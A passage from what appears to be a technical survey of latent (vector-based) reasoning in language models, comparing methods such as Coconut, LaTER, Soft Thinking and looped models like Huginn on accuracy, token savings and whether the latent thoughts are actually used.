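| Same schedule, pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same schedule, no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| iCoT (finer schedule, no thoughts) | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Thoughts, no schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer with no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, the training schedule accounts for nearly all of Coconut's gain. Coconut scored 20.3 points higher than answering directly, and a version with the schedule but no latent thoughts scored 18.8 points higher. A version with latent thoughts but no schedule gained nothing. The Meta team says computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks.

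The result was different on school mathematics, where the schedule alone gave 5.1 of Coconut's 17.6-point gain on GSM8K and pause tokens brought that to 7.6. The last 10 points came from feeding the hidden state back in, so the thoughts themselves seem to have helped. But iCoT, an earlier method that removes the written solution one token at a time, scored 30.0% with no thoughts, achieving about three-quarters of Coconut's gain. That score comes from another paper with a different training set-up, but it still suggests that a better schedule could have provided much of that 10-point gain.

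These ablations compare models that went through different training. It is also possible to take one finished model and remove its thoughts at test time, which shows whether that model depends on them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this with GPT-2:

| Accuracy with thoughts → without | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 98.0% → 97.8% |
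| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| Pause tokens on Coconut's schedule | 26.4% → 21.4% | 95.4% → 95.6% |

The 28-point drop in Coconut's GSM8K accuracy when its thoughts are removed overstates how much they help. In the Meta team's experiment, a model trained without thoughts scored 21.6%, while one trained with thoughts but tested without them scored 7.7%. The second model did worse because it had been trained with something in those positions. Training with thoughts added about 12 points.

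The result holds up well on logic tasks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from Coconut versions of four pretrained models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and ProsQA accuracy fell by at most one point. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped models after zero to five of the usual six thoughts and found that they often gave the same answers to logic puzzles with no thoughts as with all six. They suggest that the tasks are too easy to need the thoughts, or that the gains come from the training itself.

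Latent reasoning's advantage over written reasoning may also be limited to small models. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 scored 85.3% on ProsQA with written reasoning and 99.0% with Coconut. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scores were 98.3% and 100%.

### Why the superposition collapses

The Meta team had some direct evidence for breadth-first search. They stopped Coconut partway and looked at which concept it would write next. In one puzzle, the most likely concept after the first thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After the second, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. The model seems to have kept both branches open and then settled on the better one.

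In the model with pause tokens, where no thought feeds into the next, Aswal and colleagues found that probability gathered on the correct branch deeper in the graph, as it did in Coconut. When they kept the feedback but shuffled the training stages, the pattern reversed, so it appears to come from the training schedule.

The model may have used something even if removing it has no effect, because a second route to the answer may have taken over. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran another test. They corrupted the model's internal state by giving it a different question, then restored the original state at chosen positions and measured how far this recovered the original answer. On the graph puzzles, restoring the state at the question helped recover the answer, but restoring it at the thoughts had no effect.

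Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' readings of the hidden states suggest that Coconut took a shortcut, finding the answer while reading the question and then copying it from thought to thought. In five-step ProsQA problems, the final answer already ranked first before the first thought and stayed there throughout. In the model that wrote its reasoning, the correct next node ranked first, and the final answer did so only at the last step.

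They blame pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next word. To test this, they fed equal blends of several tokens into Pythia-1B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words and near zero when it puts nearly all of it on one. Early in training, the entropy in the last layer stayed close to its maximum. It then fell steadily until the finished model reduced almost any blend to a single word. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with Coconut did not undo this. Soft-token methods, which feed a model weighted blends of word vectors, have the same problem. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ processed such blends almost exactly as it processed the most likely single word.

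These experiments are good evidence against superposition in Coconut and similar fine-tuned models, but they don't rule it out in all models. None of them tested a model that used continuous thoughts throughout pretraining, and such a model might never learn to collapse those thoughts.

### Giving a model another question's thought

On arithmetic, models do depend on their thoughts. A thought might carry results for the particular problem, or it might work like a soft prompt, a learned set of vectors that is the same for every question and prepares the model for the task. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), which studies latent reasoning in chemistry, points out that removing the thoughts cannot distinguish between these two explanations. A test has to leave the thoughts in place and change their content.

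*CALR* (2026) found an extreme case in RoT, a latent reasoner built around images of written-out reasoning. Removing RoT's latent vectors cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from another question gave 0.42, and using the same constant vectors every time gave 0.43. The model needed some vectors to be present in order to answer, but it didn't need them to contain information about the problem.

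Ouali and colleagues, who developed FLaRe, devised a twin test for GSM8K. They change one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer, then insert the model's thought for the twin into the original question. The model is following the thought if it gives the twin's answer, and working from the question if it gives the original answer.

| | Answers that follow the twin's reasoning |
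|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97% |
| FLaRe, after its first training stage | 40% |
| FLaRe, after its second | 37% |
| CODI | 32% |
| PCCoT | 28% |
| Coconut | 7% |

The gap between written reasoning and the other methods is probably smaller than it appears. Written reasoning solves only about 60% of GSM8K questions in these models, so its 97% must include answers that follow a wrong solution. A latent method seems to get no credit when its thought for the twin is wrong, which Ouali and colleagues say happens often because many twins are harder than the originals. Among pairs where FLaRe had already answered both questions correctly, its rate was 91% after the first stage and 76% after the second. Those figures better measure whether the model uses a good thought when it has one.

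FLaRe's second stage raised accuracy by almost four points and lowered how often the model followed its thoughts. One possible reason is that the extra training taught the model to get more of the answer straight from the question.

Ouali and colleagues measured Coconut's 7% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, where Coconut scores only about a point higher than answering directly, so there was little useful reasoning to follow. On GPT-2, Coconut's thoughts did carry information specific to the problem. When Aswal and colleagues corrupted the question in an arithmetic problem, restoring all the original thoughts together recovered the original answer better than restoring any other part they tried.

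Single thoughts matter less. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. In several of the models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of answers on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. Answers changed less often in stronger models, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters. These models might have better alternative ways to reach the answer, or might do more of the computation before the first thought.

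### Intermediate results in the vectors

If thoughts carry results for a particular problem, we should be able to read some of those results. The usual method is to project a thought into the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a word, and look at the most likely tokens. The Meta team found that Coconut's first thought on a word problem often corresponded to an intermediate value in the calculation.

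Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this more widely. They searched the thoughts for the numbers in the known solutions to each GSM8K problem, working backwards from the answer. Allowing for numbers that already appear in the question, they recovered a complete solution in 71% to 93% of the problems that the models got right, but in only 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. The difference would probably be smaller if the numbers were there by accident. Some difference is unavoidable, though, because a model that gets the answer right must have the last number of the solution available.

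Ouali and colleagues also used a stricter standard that required every intermediate result to appear in the right order. FLaRe met it on 49% of questions, CODI on 39%, Coconut on 19% and PCCoT on 8%. PCCoT's low figure is odd because it was nearly as accurate as CODI. Its thoughts may hold results in a form that this method can't read, or it may rely on them less.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) also links the content of thoughts to accuracy. A separate network was trained to reconstruct written steps from the thoughts of different models, and the more it could recover, the more accurate the model tended to be. The paper's experiments also help explain why Coconut needs its training schedule. When the model learned only from the final answer, nearly all of the training signal reached the first thought and very little reached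 the other five, and the model did no better than one without thoughts.

Being able to read a number from a model doesn't prove that the model used it. Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, although the pause-token model was much less accurate. The evidence that models use these numbers is convincing for arithmetic because the removal and restoration experiments agree with the readings, but the two don't agree for the graph puzzles.

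How much time latent thoughts could save depends on what they contain. Aswal and colleagues found little evidence on GSM8K that a single thought holds several intermediate results at once. The thoughts look more like compact notes than a parallel search. Compact notes shorten the reasoning by a roughly constant factor, such as six vectors in place of 25 tokens, and the number of vectors would still have to grow with the number of steps. The theorem describes a far larger saving, one that grows with the size of the problem, but so far only small models trained from scratch have shown the mechanism behind it.

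### Reasoning absorbed into the weights

On ProsQA, the training schedule seems to have taught GPT-2 to do in one forward pass the reasoning it used to write out. That is still a real saving for the user, even though the latent thoughts contributed little to it.

If the training schedule provides the gain, developers can leave out the latent thoughts. On ProsQA, Coconut without thoughts generated 8.2 tokens per question instead of 14.2 and was 1.5 points less accurate, while iCoT also used 8.2 tokens and was slightly more accurate than full Coconut. Training would also take less compute. Coconut has to produce its thoughts one after another during training, so six thoughts take seven forward passes, while a model without thoughts needs one. The trained model would also run as an ordinary transformer, with no changes. For these tasks, the fair baseline for a latent method is a model trained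 on the same schedule without thoughts, because a comparison with written reasoning alone can't separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of the training.

Reasoning that a model absorbs in training still has to fit into the layers of one forward pass. A model can learn shortcuts for problems with up to six steps, especially from hundreds of thousands of similar examples. When a problem has hundreds of steps that depend on one another, there may be no shortcut that fits. Continuous thoughts could in principle overcome this limit, but only if the model uses them to build one result on another. The model could solve the logic puzzles without doing this, so its scores on them are little evidence of whether it can.

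Latent reasoning has so far done poorly on longer solutions. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) compared CODI with their own method, C-MTP, on three kinds of written solution. With equations of about 25 tokens or short sentences of about 62, both methods were reasonably close to written reasoning in accuracy. On MATH, a set of harder problems, they used solutions of about 350 tokens that a language model had written in its usual style. Both methods fell to roughly 35% of the accuracy of written reasoning.

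That last test used problems that were harder as well as longer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. But CODI's fixed number of thoughts can't be the only reason for the drop, because C-MTP did about as badly. C-MTP replaces every few tokens of a solution with one vector, so it produces more vectors for longer solutions.

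## Larger models, harder problems and specialised tasks

On hard maths, science and programming problems, latent methods have saved much less than they did on school arithmetic. Those that match the accuracy of written reasoning cut tokens by roughly 10% to 40%, and they still need thousands of steps per problem. Methods that compress the whole solution into a few vectors keep the reasoning short but get most hard maths problems wrong. The largest speedups are in narrow tasks such as product recommendation, where the answer is short and the model may not need to reason at all when it runs.

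The tests are much harder than GSM8K. MATH-500 has 500 competition-level problems, and AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, has 30 a year. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench test programming.

Two methods have results on large models that already reason well in writing. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a short latent phase before the written reasoning. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces each written word with a blend of likely words, though *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from running the same method. Two other methods have results on smaller models. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer after very few vectors, and *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues,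 2026) keeps the written text and adds a latent channel beside it.

In the table, arrows run from written reasoning to the latent method, and a dash means that the paper's main results give no figure.

| Method and model | Test | Accuracy | Tokens | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTER (trained), Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 70.0% → 80.0% | 15,730 → 10,575 (−33%) | – |
| LaTER (trained), Qwen3-14B | GPQA | 62.6% → 63.1% | 6,301 → 3,885 (−38%) | – |
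| LaTER (untrained), R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 33.3% → 30.0% | 18,546 → 11,622 (−37%) | – |
| LaTER (untrained), OLMo3-32B-Think | AIME 2025 | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,042 → 13,251 (−22%) | – |
| LaTER (untrained), OLMo3-32B-Think | MATH-500 | 97.6% → 93.6% | 4,197 → 3,427 (−18%) | – |
| Soft Thinking, QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 76.9% → 83.3% | 12,080 → 10,627 (−12%) | – |
| Soft Thinking, QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 62.0% → 62.7% | 9,986 → 7,535 (−25%) | – |
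| Soft Thinking, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME 2024 | 70.4% → 73.3% | 8,684 → 6,644 (−23%) | – |
| Soft Thinking, rerun on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 72.1% → 62.0% | – | – |
| Latent Thought Flow, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 17.3%, no written baseline | 1 vector | – |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1B base model | MATH-500 | no consistent change | 620 → 607 (−2%) | 2.3% fewer tokens per second |

### Latent steps before written reasoning

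Feeding a hidden state straight back as the next input, as Coconut does, doesn't work in a large model without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on QwQ-32B, the model solved no problems from AIME or LiveCodeBench and ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens every time. They point out that small models usually use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn hidden states back into tokens. Models above about 7 billion parameters usually have separate matrices for the two steps, so a hidden state is unlike any input the model has received before.

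LaTER therefore converts each hidden state first. If $W_{in}$ is the input matrix and $W_{out}$ the output matrix, the input after hidden state $h_s$ is

$e_{s+1} = W_a h_s$, with $W_a \approx W_{out}^{\dagger} W_{in}$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Roughly speaking, the conversion undoes the output matrix and applies the input one. The model takes latent steps until its next-word probabilities are spread very widely, or until the most likely next token is one that would end the text. It then writes out its reasoning in the usual way, with the latent steps still in its KV cache.

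This saved tokens in most tests without any training. Averaged over seven tests, accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-14B and fell by about 0.7 points for each of the other two models. Accuracy also depended heavily on the stopping rule. With a fixed number of latent steps, Qwen3-14B scored at most 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% with written reasoning and 73.3% with the adaptive rule.

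Li, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on 69,745 examples to use latent steps. For each problem, a stronger model had written a brief outline of the solution and then a shortened version of the full reasoning. The number of latent steps was about half the number of tokens in the outline, which came to 41 on average.

The trained model solved 24 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 (80.0%), up from 21. Every AIME score in the paper is a whole number of problems, so each probably comes from a single attempt, and a difference of three problems could easily be luck. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose less, from 93.4% to 96.4%, but this gain was measured on 500 problems, of which the trained model solved 15 more.

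LaTER's reasoning is still almost entirely written. If the trained model takes about as many latent steps as its training examples did, they make up less than half a per cent of the 10,575 tokens it uses on an AIME problem. It saves about 5,000 tokens because the written reasoning is shorter after the latent phase. The forty or so latent vectors might hold a plan that helps the model avoid some false starts. They might also work like a soft prompt, making the model write more briefly regardless of their content. Giving the model latent steps from a different problem would help distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments don't include that test.

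Whatever the explanation, this saving should reduce computation and time more directly than most in this field, because the token counts include the latent steps and each latent step takes about one forward pass, as a written token does. A third fewer tokens should mean about a third less of both, even on a busy server.

### Training a model to write less

A simpler way to save tokens is to train a model to write shorter text, which needs no new kind of input and no changes to the software that runs the model. For comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B on the same shortened solutions in the same way, but without the latent steps. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

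| | Original model | Trained on shorter text | Trained LaTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% (15,730) | 73.3% (12,687) | 80.0% (10,575) |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% (3,472) | 94.0% (3,014) | 96.4% (2,541) |
| GPQA | 62.6% (6,301) | 61.1% (5,885) | 63.1% (3,885) |
| HumanEval+ | 90.8% (2,427) | 90.2% (2,071) | 92.2% (1,776) |
| MBPP+ | 82.0% (2,144) | 78.0% (1,817) | 82.8% (1,717) |
| GSM8K | 92.7% (879) | 94.1% (743) | 94.8% (644) |

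Shorter text alone saved 59% as many tokens as LaTER on AIME and about half as many on MATH-500, but only 17% as many on GPQA. LaTER was also more accurate than the shorter-text model on every test. This is the best evidence so far that latent steps add something on hard problems, because both models learned from the same solutions.

However, the shorter-text model may not have been a strong baseline. The solutions it was trained on were on average 39% shorter than the originals, but its own output shrank by only 7% to 19%. The learning rate was very low, at $10^{-7}$, which may be why the training had so little effect on length. The training also didn't reward short answers directly. *Thinking in Latents* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) mentions several other ways to save written tokens, such as prompts that ask for concise reasoning, methods that skip uninformative tokens and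 rules that stop the model once it seems confident. LaTER wasn't compared with any of these, so we don't know how much of an advantage it would have over the best of them.

### Blends of words

Soft Thinking needs no training. Instead of picking one next token, it keeps the probabilities and feeds back the weighted average of the token vectors,

$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $e_k$ is its vector. In practice the sum includes only the 10 or 15 most likely tokens. When the likeliest token is the one that ends the reasoning, the model goes back to ordinary text for its answer.

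Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why this should help. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the words the model might have written first. They approximate this by moving the average inside the model:

$\sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \approx p\left(y \mid x, \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, t\right)$

Applying this at every step would let one run replace an enormous number of written chains. But the two sides are guaranteed to be equal only if the model's output depends linearly on its input, and a transformer is highly nonlinear.

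Wu, Lu and colleagues tested whether a model follows several words at once. They took nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B on AIME problems and compared what the model predicted after a blend with what it predicted after each of the top two words alone. The prediction after the blend was almost the same as after the most likely word, and usually had almost nothing in common with the prediction after the second. They also built blends with 60% of one word and 40% of another. Both words influenced the first two or three layers, but the 60% word had increasingly more influence in later layers. This agrees with the collapse that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found in the same model. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which presents a later method that combines soft thinking with reinforcement learning, still explains the benefit of soft thinking by describing the model as exploring several trajectories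 in parallel.

If the most likely word dominates, Soft Thinking should behave much like greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word. The scores are mostly consistent with this. On eight tests, plain Soft Thinking averaged 2.3 to 6.4 points below ordinary sampling on three 32-billion-parameter models. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it scored 62.0% on AIME 2024, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 76.7%. Both papers report 72.1% for written reasoning.

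Part of the difference may come from a second component, Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a set number of steps in a row. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, QwQ-32B scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 without Cold Stop, below both sampled written reasoning (76.9%) and greedy written reasoning (80.0%). With Cold Stop, it scored 83.3%. On LiveCodeBench, Soft Thinking without Cold Stop scored 57.0%, almost the same as greedy decoding at 57.4%, and adding Cold Stop raised this to 62.7%. Neither written baseline had Cold Stop, although it doesn't require blended words, so an early-stopping rule for ordinary text might have provided much of the gain.

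The headline figures favour Soft Thinking in two other ways. First, Zhang and colleagues report the best result from up to 16 combinations of the two Cold Stop settings, and choosing the best of 16 runs can add several points on a test with 30 problems. Second, their main token counts include only the problems that a method solved. With all three models, greedy decoding, which requires no extra computation, cut tokens on the programming tests by more than Soft Thinking did, though its average accuracy fell while Soft Thinking's rose slightly.

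Wu, Lu and colleagues did find a version that beats ordinary sampling. They add random noise to the probabilities before blending, so that a less likely word sometimes dominates. Averaged over the eight tests, this version scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than sampling. Their main results don't include token counts for it, so they are evidence that it is slightly more accurate but can't show whether it is more efficient.

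### Hard maths in one vector

Latent Thought Flow goes much further than LaTER in replacing text. The model samples a series of vectors, decides after each one whether to stop, and then writes only its answer. During training, each series of $T$ vectors receives the reward

$R = V e^{-0.03\,T}$

where $V$ is higher when the answer is correct and when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Each extra vector therefore costs about 3% of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the model towards whichever series earns the most. Zou and colleagues use a different technique, a generative flow network, which trains the model to sample each series in proportion to its reward, so several good routes to an answer can survive.

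The number of vectors varies with the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used an average of 3.4 vectors for GSM8K and 1.2 for an easier set of word problems. The paper's headline figures, a 9.5% rise in accuracy and a 27.2% fall in reasoning length, are averages over comparisons with earlier latent methods, whose reasoning was already very short. With the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the best of those methods used 3.9 vectors and the new one used 3.4, a saving of about half a forward pass per question.

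The written-reasoning baseline is too weak to be informative. It scored 19.2% on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter model, and its solutions averaged 120 to 122 tokens on every task, which suggests that a length limit may have cut many of them off. Zou and colleagues only prompted these models to reason, whereas they trained the latent ones. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, did fine-tune Llama models to write their reasoning, and those models beat latent ones more than twice their size:

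| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned written reasoning | 50.0% | 58.9% | – |
| Latent Thought Flow | 37.1% | 48.3% | 53.1% |

Scores on harder maths are very low. Zou and colleagues trained the model to use a single vector to solve problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. The 8-billion-parameter model got 17.3% right. The paper gives no score for written reasoning on this test, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same size and writes about 2,900 tokens per problem, scored 82.6% on MATH-500 in the LaTER experiments. The comparison is rough because that model had far more training in reasoning, but even ordinary 1-billion-parameter models that Wang, Cai and colleagues trained from scratch scored 42% to 47% on MATH-500 with written reasoning.

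Sampling ten series of vectors instead of one raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average score from 59.7% to 62.1%. Zou and colleagues describe the reasoning length as nearly unchanged, at 1.93 vectors instead of 1.91. That figure must count only one series, because sampling ten takes about ten times the latent computation of sampling one.

### Why short chains are a poor guide

Most of the large percentage cuts reported in this field come from very short chains. Sheshanarayana and colleagues report that their method, AdaAnchor, cuts generated tokens by 92% to 93% by refining a few vectors before it answers. On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tokens fell from 28 to 2, and accuracy fell from 20.0% to 16.0%. The saving of 26 tokens doesn't count the roughly three extra passes that refine the vectors. LaTER's cut on AIME was smaller in percentage terms, at 33%, but it removed about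 200 times as many tokens per problem.

Latent reasoning has more room to save time on long chains than on short ones. When the written solution is only 25 tokens long, reading the question and writing the answer take up a noticeable share of the time, which limits the possible speedup. With a chain of 10,000 tokens, almost all the time goes into reasoning. Long chains also contain repeated checks and abandoned attempts that could be cut, while a GSM8K-Aug solution is a bare list of equations. But a model can also learn to leave out repetition in ordinary text, so this saving doesn't necessarily require latent reasoning.

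Long chains are also harder to replace because their steps can depend on exact earlier values. Six vectors can hold the few intermediate results of a school problem, but a competition problem may need dozens of such steps, and one wrong value can spoil everything after it. Li, Wang and colleagues say they keep the written phase for this reason, since the model can check its algebra there symbol by symbol.

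Small errors can also build up when a model keeps receiving inputs of a kind that was absent from its training. Without Cold Stop, Soft Thinking models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A test with six latent steps would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

Coconut has to produce its thoughts one after another during training as well as inference. A chain of 1,000 thoughts would therefore take about 1,000 sequential passes for each training example, which would be impractical for a large model.

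Even among short chains, the number of steps does not reliably predict how long a method takes. Wang, Peng and colleagues timed several methods with GPT-2 on the same hardware. Coconut and CODI both used six forward passes, but Coconut took 101 milliseconds per question and CODI took 240. Written reasoning used about 26 passes and took 350 milliseconds, so CODI cut the passes by 77% but the time by only 31%.

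### A hidden state alongside each word

The full-bandwidth transformer deals with the training problem and keeps the written chain. At each step the model writes a token as usual, but its next input combines that token's vector $e_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$

The matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom layer without being reduced to a single word.

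Training this exactly would require processing a text one token at a time. Wang, Cai and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model up to three times. The first pass is ordinary, and in each later pass every position receives the hidden state that its neighbour had in the previous pass. Each pass processes all positions in parallel, so training takes two or three passes instead of thousands. They use extra passes only in the last quarter of pretraining. In one test the model remained stable after 1,000 rounds of feedback, although it had trained with at most three passes. The schedule has to be chosen carefully, because one that was stable with 200 billion tokens of training text became unstable with 400 billion.

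A model that can pass on its hidden state doesn't need to write down as much, and the 1-billion-parameter base model often wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 when the prompt contained no worked examples. In one case, it went straight to the decimal expansion of 137/500, while the same model without feedback used more than 300 tokens on long division. The effect was weaker when the prompt contained worked examples and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. In the 137/500 example, it disappeared after instruction tuning. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that the example solutions cause this, because ordinary models wrote them and imitating them brings back the wordy style. Training the model on its own solutions might keep its answers short, but they haven't tried it.

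Broader measurements on the base model show that the saving can be small. With feedback, average length on MATH-500 fell from 620 tokens to 607, and on HumanEval, another programming test, it rose from 132 to 138. Each token also took slightly longer to generate, 4.78 milliseconds instead of 4.67. Multiplying average length by time per token gives about 2.9 seconds for a MATH-500 solution with or without feedback, so there would be no saving in time.

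The better result is in training. After instruction tuning, the feedback model trained on 200 billion tokens scored within a percentage point of an ordinary model trained on 400 billion on all four maths and programming tests (for example, 67.9% against 68.4% on GSM8K). Including tuning and the extra passes, the feedback model used the equivalent of about 310 billion tokens of training, and the ordinary model about 418 billion. That would be a saving of roughly a quarter, but it comes from one pair of small models.

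### Puzzles and recommendations

Small models that reason in vectors can be very cheap to run on a single kind of puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a 150-million-parameter model for ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples and use it to complete a new grid. With two attempts per puzzle, the model solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles at a calculated cost of $0.0007 each. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model from OpenAI, scored 34.2% at its lowest effort setting and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut.

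This is a strong result for such a small model, but the comparison with Luna favours BDH-CQ because the $0.0007 is the cost of renting a processor for 0.85 seconds, while Luna's figure is a retail price. BDH-CQ also trained on puzzles of this type, so its low cost may owe as much to specialisation as to latent reasoning. A low price per attempt is of limited use if the model fails on seven puzzles out of ten. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems for these puzzles, lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 84.7% for $0.17 per puzzle. Gemini costs about 240 times as much as BDH-CQ, but it solves most of the puzzles that a small model would leave unsolved.

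The practical case for latent reasoning is stronger in recommendation systems. Some now use a language model that writes out why a customer might want something before it names a product. The answer is only a few tokens long, but the reasoning can run to hundreds or thousands, and the system has to respond quickly to huge numbers of people. *WhisperRec* (2026) reports that latent reasoning handled 17.5 times as many queries per second as written reasoning, almost as many as a model that doesn't reason. This result measures how much traffic a server can handle, which most reported speedups in this field do not.

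The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives a larger figure, a 200-fold cut in the cost of reasoning tokens, but this covers only the reasoning, not the system's total running time.

*Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (Su, Kong and Cheng, 2026) describes LatentRec, a Tencent system that uses latent steps only during training. A small module with 2.5 million parameters repeatedly updates the model's hidden state, and every intermediate state is trained to predict the start of the code for the right product. When serving customers, the system skips these steps and answers directly. On three Amazon datasets, its latency was 18.3 times lower than that of a model trained to write out its reasoning, with each handling one request at a time. The right product also appeared among its top ten suggestions 4% to 5% more often, in relative terms.

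LatentRec is therefore fast because it doesn't reason at inference, much like the versions of Coconut that solved logic puzzles without their latent thoughts. This works well when past purchases provide a correct answer for every training example and one forward pass is enough to predict it. Neither condition is likely to hold for a long proof or a large programming task.

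## What extra loops buy when a looped model is run

The published looped models gain a lot from their first few loops and much less from later ones. Most become less accurate when they run more loops than they did in training.

### How Huginn repeats a block

Huginn, the first looped language model at a scale of billions of parameters, comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics. It has only eight layers. Two input layers turn the text into vectors, $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then runs $r$ times, and two output layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The block starts from random noise, $s_0$, and computes

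$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$

for $i = 1$ up to $r$. It receives $e$ again in every loop, which ties the computation to the text and makes the result depend less on the noise. With 32 loops, a token goes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

During training, the number of loops varied randomly, averaging about 32, so the model learned to give usable predictions at many depths. To save memory, training adjusted the block using only the last eight loops. The first two attempts failed. In one, the model produced the same hidden state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the results of earlier loops, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Different normalisation layers and a lower learning rate solved the problem.

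A simple rule can also determine when Huginn stops looping. After each loop, the rule compares the next-token probabilities with those from the loop before and ends the computation once they barely change. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, stopping this way lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than questions about high-school mathematics.

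### What "equivalent to 50 billion parameters" means

According to the paper's abstract, Huginn keeps improving up to a computation load "equivalent to 50 billion parameters". The figure describes work done. The repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion, so 32 loops use $32 \times 1.5 + 2 = 50$ billion parameters per token, counting repeats. An ordinary model with 50 billion parameters does about as much arithmetic, but Geiping and colleagues don't compare Huginn with one. The ordinary models in their tests have at most 12 billion:

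| | Parameters | Training tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 loops | 3.5B | 0.8T | 65.2% | 31.4% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| Pythia | 12B | 0.3T | 66.7% | 24.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| OLMo (first version) | 7B | 2.5T | 75.5% | 28.4% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| OLMo (July 2024) | 7B | 2.75T | 77.8% | 50.2% | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 4T | 80.5% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 10.4% |

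HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a short description, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Huginn did much better than the older models at mathematics and had the highest score on HumanEval, helped by its training data. OLMo 2 was well ahead on the other three tests. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model. By that estimate, Huginn and OLMo 2 used about the same total computation in training ($32 \times 0.8$ against $7 \times 4$), but OLMo 2 uses about a seventh as much per token as Huginn when it runs. OLMo 2 also had better data, and Huginn's training skipped the usual final stage with a falling learning rate, so looping may not be the cause of the gap.

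A better test of the loops is to compare Huginn with a model that has the same eight layers and training data but doesn't loop. After training on 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8K with 32 loops, and the non-looped model scored 2.2%. On HellaSwag, they scored 48.8% and 37.3%. Both models have the same number of parameters, but Huginn used about 14 times as much computation per token.

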